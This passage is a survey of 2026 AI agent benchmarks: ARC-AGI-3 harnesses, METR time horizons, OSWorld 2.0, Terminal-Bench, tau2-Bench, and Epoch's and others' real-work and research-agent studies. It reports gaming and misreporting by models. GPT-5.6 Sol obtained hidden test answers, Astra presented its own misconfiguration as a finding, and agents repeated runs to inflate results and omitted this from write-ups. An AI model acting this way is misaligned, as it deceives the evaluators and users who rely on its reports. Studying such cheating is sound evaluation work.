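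When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private set, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### What the harness changed

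The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ mainly in what the model could remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses its private reasoning after every move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves that reasoning and compacts the history when it grows too long.

OpenAI had already tried this in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers found that the model did so badly because it was working out the game afresh at every turn. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and once the history passed 175,000 characters the harness dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens.

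Later models show similar gaps. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2%.

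Astra's best results in the two harnesses came at different levels of reasoning effort, but this hardly affects the comparison. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. In the standard harness, the model probably spent much of its reasoning reconstructing its earlier conclusions. The better result was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. That is still about $340 a game, while a human tester played several games for less than half that amount.

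After OpenAI's July results, The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defends its standard harness as the fairest way to compare models from different companies. OpenAI replies that its products retain reasoning, so the standard harness tests a model under conditions that its users rarely meet. The adapter result is more relevant to what agents can do, because the adapter is a general form of short-term memory and contains no information about the games. The standard result is also informative, because a task that lasts for months will outgrow any context window, and the agent will then depend on its choice of what to write down. Astra was clearly worse at making that choice.

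Some other harnesses do contain advice about the games. ARC Prize has good reason to distrust their scores, because such advice can solve some games without helping on others. Before the release, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of these harnesses, from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

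NVIDIA's (2026) result with its AVO harness needs similar caution because it comes from the 25 public games. AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score on them from a baseline of 30% to 100%, completing all 183 levels. ARC Prize refuses to count public scores as progress, because the public games are easier and anyone can study them. To demonstrate this, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. AVO instead combines persistent notes with a supervisor that steps in when the main agent gets stuck. NVIDIA had first used it to speed up programs for its own chips, where it tried more than 500 ideas and produced code up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. The same design therefore also worked on an engineering problem, although NVIDIA changed the tools and the evaluation for the games.

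Another harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a score of 98.98% on the public games with Claude models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model and kept the better result. This inflates the score, because an agent meeting a problem for the first time gets no second attempt.

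The competition on the fully private games allows neither commercial models nor internet access. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card in nine hours. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a few moves at a time and writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which survive when the context window fills up. It does no training on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in its context or its files.

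High scores could also reflect training on similar games, which a developer can generate in large numbers. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 once used those tests' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the codes. The private games make such training harder, but it is impossible to tell from a score alone how much the training helped. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the foundation has not said that Astra has human-level intelligence in general.

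### Togelius's argument

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI still cannot play a video game it has never seen. According to NYU's account, reinforcement learning needs millions or billions of simulated plays and produces an agent specialized in one game. Planning systems like those for chess and Go adapt more easily, but they look ahead by simulating moves, and few modern video games can run fast enough for that. Language models do badly at unfamiliar games because they have learned from text, not from sequences of game states and actions. By the same account, when language models do succeed, it is often because of software that somebody wrote for that game.

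Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether an AI can learn a game it has never seen, without massive simulation, in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours.

Togelius and colleagues' criticism of reinforcement learning holds up well. OpenAI Five spent 45,000 years on *Dota 2*, or almost 400 million hours. Their criticism of language models was also true of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, but it was no longer true by September. Astra was then learning games from the semi-private set as it played them, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. The adapter was not written for any particular game, and it provided a way to build up knowledge during a long interaction, which Togelius and colleagues thought language models lacked.

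Their conclusion still holds in a narrower form, because an ARC-AGI-3 game is much simpler than most games on sale. The foundation designed each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and most take only a few. A new commercial game may require the player to aim at moving targets, navigate a three-dimensional building and remember a conversation from ten hours earlier. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better example, but it is turn-based and its predecessor was already well known. None of these results covers the test that Togelius and colleagues proposed.

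Togelius and colleagues also infer that an AI that cannot handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. This inference is weaker. When Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in March, programmers were already using models of its generation for paid work, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledged the success of coding agents. Togelius and colleagues answer that programming is much like a game and that developers have trained models on it intensively. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that an agent's usefulness in a job depends on how closely the job resembles its training. A low score on unfamiliar games would then be weak evidence about the jobs it can already do. A perfect score also doesn't show that an agent could run the shop in the previous section.

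### Real-time play and long campaigns

In most of the recent successes, including ARC-AGI-3, *Pokémon* and *Slay the Spire*, the game waits for the agent. In *Doom II*, the monsters keep moving while a model thinks, so its chosen action may no longer make sense by the time it answers. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues therefore made a version of VideoGameBench that pauses the game during each decision. Pausing brought Gemini 2.5 Pro no additional progress in total. It averaged 0.48% across the ten test games in the original version and 1.6% across the three in the paused version, and both averages amount to 4.8% of a single game. This suggests that slow responses were not the main thing holding that model back in 2025.

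Response speed could matter more for a stronger model. SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in November 2025, plays three-dimensional games in real time. It uses a Gemini model to follow a person's instructions, watches the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. After learning from recordings of people, it could practise on tasks that another Gemini model set and scored, and DeepMind used those attempts to train a better version. SIMA 2 completed more tasks than the first SIMA in games that neither had trained on. DeepMind acknowledged that it struggled with very long tasks and that its memory of what it had done was short because a longer context would have slowed its responses.

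On ARC-AGI-3, Astra could keep a long record of its reasoning and consult it before every move, however long that took. AlphaStar, by contrast, reacted quickly and remembered the match, but only after training on that one game. None of these experiments shows one agent that can learn an unfamiliar game, keep a long memory and also react in real time. A kitchen robot needs to react in real time, but much office work doesn't require it, since a reply to an email can wait a minute.

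Working out a goal is also different from pursuing one for a long time. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to discover what completes a level, and it learns that its guess was correct when the level ends. The designers set the goal in advance, and a human would take a few minutes to complete the level. In a *Pokémon* campaign, the agent knows from the start that it has to become champion. The difficulty is in the thousands of actions this takes, during which the agent may forget which route it has tried or spend hours without getting closer.

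*AgentOdyssey*, by Zhang, Wen and colleagues, generates new text adventures to study this longer kind of play. Each step takes ten minutes of game time, the world changes whether or not the agent acts, and the agent cannot reset it. In one example, the player finds a recipe for a key and has to write it down because the recipe will not appear again. The player gets the materials to make the key only much later. The key opens a library where a merchant buys ore, but by then the ore is lying on a balcony where the player dropped it. Enemies are also stronger between midnight and one o'clock. The agent is not told this, so it has to notice the pattern from earlier attacks.

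Agents built on stronger models got further in these games, and a record of recent steps helped several designs, but the best agent remained far below human performance. The comparison with ARC-AGI-3 is loose because the studies used different models and harnesses. Still, the two tests require different uses of memory. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 applies a rule soon after discovering it and can discard it when the next game begins. In AgentOdyssey, an agent has to recognise that a fact is worth keeping hundreds of steps before it becomes useful.

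## Benchmarks of work done on a computer

Unlike a game, office work doesn't come with a score. To compare agents at it, researchers have to write the tasks, define success and choose a scale that covers both two-minute and two-day jobs. METR, whose data Ord used for the half-life model, measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task must be hard to split into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense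 only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

METR then measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and times them. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

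The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR chooses the harness beforehand using a separate, smaller set of tasks. Afterwards, reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

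Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 to 20 minutes changes the exponent as much as going from 5 to 10 hours. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n variants a weight of 1/√n.

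Setting P(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives the p-horizon:

tₚ = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR calculated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. At p = 0.8, the expression in brackets is 1/4, so 70 = 719 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.6. With that slope, the 90% horizon is

719 × (1/9)^(1/0.6) ≈ 18 minutes

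The curve is also shallow for longer tasks, with an estimated 37% chance that the model completes a 30-hour task. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result.

All these figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code might finish a "12-hour" task much sooner.

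The 50% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks were in the first group could rely on the agent for those tasks much more than the average suggests.

### Where the suite runs out

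Version 1.1 of the suite dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated.

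The results for strong models are imprecise because the suite has so few long tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

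The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon did rise in the same check, nearly doubling to more than two hours.

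A handful of tasks can also change the result. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did so well on a few public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

Two independent analyses looked at the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, but that their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal ratios of human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a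 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The rate of improvement is therefore better established than any single time horizon, but estimates of it also depend on the tasks used. When METR replaced its first task suite with version 1.1, its estimate of how long the time horizon had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

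By June the suite was no longer useful for the strongest models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find one.

### METR's November 2026 update

To fill the gap, METR first relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 used evidence including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR (2026) added a few tests of its own. In one, called Sunlight, the agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Another is a constrained version of a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The next version, Mythos 5.2, did so well on this test that METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be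 checked.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's new evaluation of public models, which focuses on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR still rates tasks by how long they take people, but the new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

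*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks on this suite that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is between seven and eight times the horizon of Opus 4.5, which led METR's list in January. That ratio is rough because the suites differ and the times for the longest tasks are again estimates.

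The results were much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. This is a demanding standard, since many good programmers would also struggle to design a test that METR wanted to use. But models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR had noticed related weaknesses in Mythos 5 in June. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information.

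Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning on millions of programming problems because a program can check each answer. They have no such way to check the choice of a research question, and months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Progress on verifiable tasks may therefore be weak evidence of progress on judgement. A working week is already longer than most video games take to finish, so task length is no longer a good way to separate work that agents can do from work they can't.

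### Office software: OSWorld 2.0

METR's tasks are mostly technical, while XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can use ordinary desktop software and websites. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld. Agents had largely mastered the short tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 83.5% on a revised version of the original.

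In one of the new tasks, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through the user's email and bank account, and find the employee details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes the task. It can resolve one inconsistency in the documents only by asking the user.

The researchers built copies of 31 online services, including email, banking and team chat, to make such tasks repeatable. Live websites change their layout and block automated visitors, so two agents tested a month apart would not face the same task. Each run begins from a prepared desktop with files, accounts and old messages whose contents are consistent with one another. A simulated user answers questions using only the information the researchers specified for that task.

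After the agent finishes, a program checks the final state of the files and websites against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, regardless of the steps the agent took. Language models grade what is hard to check by program, such as whether an email is appropriate, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers also looked for ways an agent could earn points without doing the work. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the program checks only the stops along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

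The benchmark reports the share of tasks an agent completes and an average partial score, and the two can be far apart. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, but its average partial score was 54.8%. It often did most of a job and then missed something that made the result wrong. On the longest tasks, the completion rate fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. Few failures came from clicking the wrong button. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Demski and Garrabrant's concern about agents that are part of a changing world is relevant here, but most of these failures are more mundane, such as not rereading the instructions as a careful human assistant would.

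Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Unlike METR's horizons, these times are the agent's own running time, which OpenAI estimated by simulation. It is unclear whether the 72.6% counts only completed tasks. If so, Astra finishes more than three times as many as Opus 4.8 did. Otherwise, the score includes partial credit, the improvement over Opus 4.8 is about 18 percentage points, and Astra may still leave many jobs unfinished.

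Differences between harnesses also make scores harder to compare. Most of the official results come from agents that use the screen, mouse and keyboard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets the agent run typed commands inside the same virtual machine, which makes it easier to search files and process long documents. In its experiments, the same language model served as the agent, the simulated user and the judge. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of agents that use only the screen, mouse and keyboard.

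### Command-line work: Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests agents that work by typing commands, as programmers and system administrators do. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling a program, training a model or repairing a badly configured system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes four parts to each task: a written instruction, a container (a sandbox with everything the task needs), a set of tests that check whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible.

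The score is the share of tasks solved, without partial credit. The benchmark comes with a simple agent that sends keystrokes to a terminal. With this agent, GPT-5.5 solved 21 (58%) of the 36 tasks that *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used for development.

The benchmark has changed as models have improved, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra already use version 4.0. A separate branch, Terminal-Bench-Science, takes its tasks from researchers' own work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0% of the 70 tasks in the first release, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 21.4%, each in its developer's harness. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

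Opus 5 also completed every public ARC-AGI-3 game in NVIDIA's harness. So a model can learn unfamiliar games with enough help and still fail at most of the technical work that scientists would like to give it.

### Customers and professionals

In τ²-Bench, which the customer-service company Sierra released in 2025, the agent works for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. It has a written policy and tools for changing the company's records. A second language model plays the customer, who knows what is wrong but explains it only in conversation. In the telephone cases, the customer can also act, for example by switching mobile data on, so the agent must give instructions a person could follow. A program then checks whether the records and the phone are in the right state.

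Sierra's benchmarks also measure consistency, because the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts, as it does with the steps of a long task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. This matters in customer service, where thousands of people bring the same problem and each expects the right answer. In the original τ-bench of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 solved 98.7% of the telephone tasks, though that figure is for single attempts. This part of the benchmark now does little to distinguish the best models.

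Agents' Last Exam covers a much wider range of occupations, with more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Agents use real software on Windows and Linux, and graders compare the resulting files with reference answers that the agents cannot see. OpenAI used this benchmark, among others, to support its claim that Astra is the best model for computer use.

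### What the benchmarks keep from games

The benchmarks use realistic work, but they retain several features that make games convenient for testing agents.

| Benchmark | Reset | Checker | Closed world | Task stated in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, version 1.1 | Every run starts afresh | Automatic scoring | Self-contained tasks | Yes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Prepared desktop restored | Checkpoints, with some judging by models | Copies of real websites | No, some facts are hidden or arrive later |
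| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | New container | Tests | Isolated container | Yes |
| τ²-Bench | Records restored | Final state of records and phone | Simulated company and customer | Policy yes, customer's problem no |

The last column varies most, and it matches where agents have had trouble. In OSWorld 2.0, agents did worst when they had to find facts they hadn't been given or keep track of facts that changed. Models also did badly on METR's judgement tasks, which differ from games in another way because people have to score them. But the near-perfect scores on τ²-Bench's telephone tasks show that agents can cope with an incomplete description if they can get the missing facts from a short conversation about a familiar kind of problem.

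These results contradict the claim that agents work only in video games, but they are weaker evidence about how agents would handle work that isn't reset after each attempt. An agent that deletes the wrong record in a benchmark loses a point, and the researchers restore the record before the next run. The benchmarks don't measure how long a real customer would have waited for a refund, or whether the agent would have noticed its mistake the following week.

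Researchers normally reset the agent along with the task, so it starts its hundredth expense claim with no notes from the first 99. A human clerk would have learned by then which receipts cause problems. Resetting keeps the attempts independent, as METR's repeated runs require, but researchers then can't tell from even a perfect score whether an agent improves with practice.

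## Studies that check what the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is useful only if a high score means that the agent did the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026 and rated one as verified and three as flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It lacked the information to judge another four. Other researchers have tested high-scoring agents under conditions closer to those of a job.

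### Agents that cheat

An agent can pass an automated test without doing the task. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In some cases, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

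The model's 50% time horizon then depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. That difference equals about 20 months of progress at the pace METR measured, one doubling every 131 days.

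METR's usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures suits an employer, who has no use for a faked result. But it understates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts assumes that they resemble the others, and they may not, since a model may cheat most often on the tasks it finds hardest. It also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the attempts as successes mixes skill at the tasks with skill at finding loopholes.

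METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the prompts in a harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A different set-up might therefore have given a clearer result.

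### Code that passes the tests but is not good enough to use

SWE-bench Verified accepts a code change if it passes a set of tests. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, also want code that is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and does not cause problems elsewhere. In March, METR (2026) published a study of how often changes that pass the tests also meet maintainers' standards.

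Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 changes written by five models. All but 31 had passed the tests. The oldest model was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (add it to the project) and gave their main reason if they would not. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

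Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of issues, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

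Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or in the wrong style. Others broke another part of the program, or failed to fix the reported problem even though they passed every test. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because many of the newly passing ones were of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the changes.

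METR does not conclude from this that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. The original human fixes averaged only about 17 lines, and companies have since replaced all five models. The study is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench scores overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to use in 2025, but the size of the gap for current models is unknown. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but they were no longer statistically significant when it included only models that were the best available at release.

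Tests can also be too strict. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check their own fix, so a different solution that works may fail them. A benchmark built on such tests understates what a model can do. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, and benchmarks without that screening may have more.

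### Everyday work at Epoch

Much office work starts from a request vaguer than a bug report, and the employee has to know what the organisation would consider good. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and the models had to gather context and use tools. Epoch graded the results with a rubric listing the requirements it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

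In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. In one task, a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics, but its chart was cluttered and hard to read.

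A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Someone also has to find the errors before fixing them, and a manager who did not already suspect the token limit might have believed Astra's finding.

Epoch had newer models to test by November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. So even the models that did best on benchmarks were not good enough to replace Epoch's staff on these tasks.

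The test covers a handful of tasks at one small research organisation, and other employers may want different kinds of charts. The standard is also demanding. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if a human had submitted them, but managers often revise a person's first draft too. In METR's study, maintainers turned down almost a third of the human-written code that their own projects had merged.

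An all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and AI failed at every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models will always look unready on the tasks that remain.

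### Inventing a method and answering a research question

Epoch also tested whether agents could make a discovery in AI research. In its InnovationEval test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way of training a model. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent technique invented by people, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, worth thousands of dollars, to come up with ideas, program them and test them repeatedly.

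Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement over an existing strong method each agent achieved:

(agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, the part of its gain that Epoch accepted as legitimate was 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, and Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

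Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5σ above the true average, so a useless method can appear to work. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this problem and repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Researchers would have to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

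SDPO is a single, favourable example of human research, since failed ideas seldom become papers. Another human team with the same computing budget might also have failed to find anything as good. Newer models got closer, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments, so knowing the idea was not enough to make it work.

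*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that, unlike the tasks in InnovationEval, gave them no number to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 to spend on running its model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who had spent months on the same question for the original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

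The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw, did all the engineering without help. But the reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished early and left more than half of their model budget unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest.

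The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. Those reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents added caveats to the text but kept the same approach, even though they still had the time and money to start again.

A poor harness could have caused these failures. Changing the harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, and in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, it changed a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes the harness a less likely explanation, though it was only one extra run.

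The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review would avoid this bias, and conferences have accepted AI-written papers after blind review. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Review decisions are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

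Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have come out since. But newer models also did badly on the judgement tasks in METR's November tests, so the weakness has persisted beyond at least one generation of models.

### Sessions without a reset

In all these studies, the agent started each task from scratch, but an assistant in daily use often does one job after another in the same session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes, using tasks from two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 simulates a person's phone, with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of software problems from 11 projects.

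Froger and colleagues had an agent do up to 20 phone tasks or 40 software tasks in one session, with its conversation and personal files carrying over from each task to the next. Changes it made to the phone's apps also carried over, but in the software sessions the researchers restored the project's code to the right version before each task. The tasks and grading were the same as in the original benchmarks, so the researchers could compare each result with a fresh attempt at the same task.

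Average success hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. Consistency fell more. The researchers ran every session several times and measured the share of tasks that an agent solved every time. This share fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4's average success fell by 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

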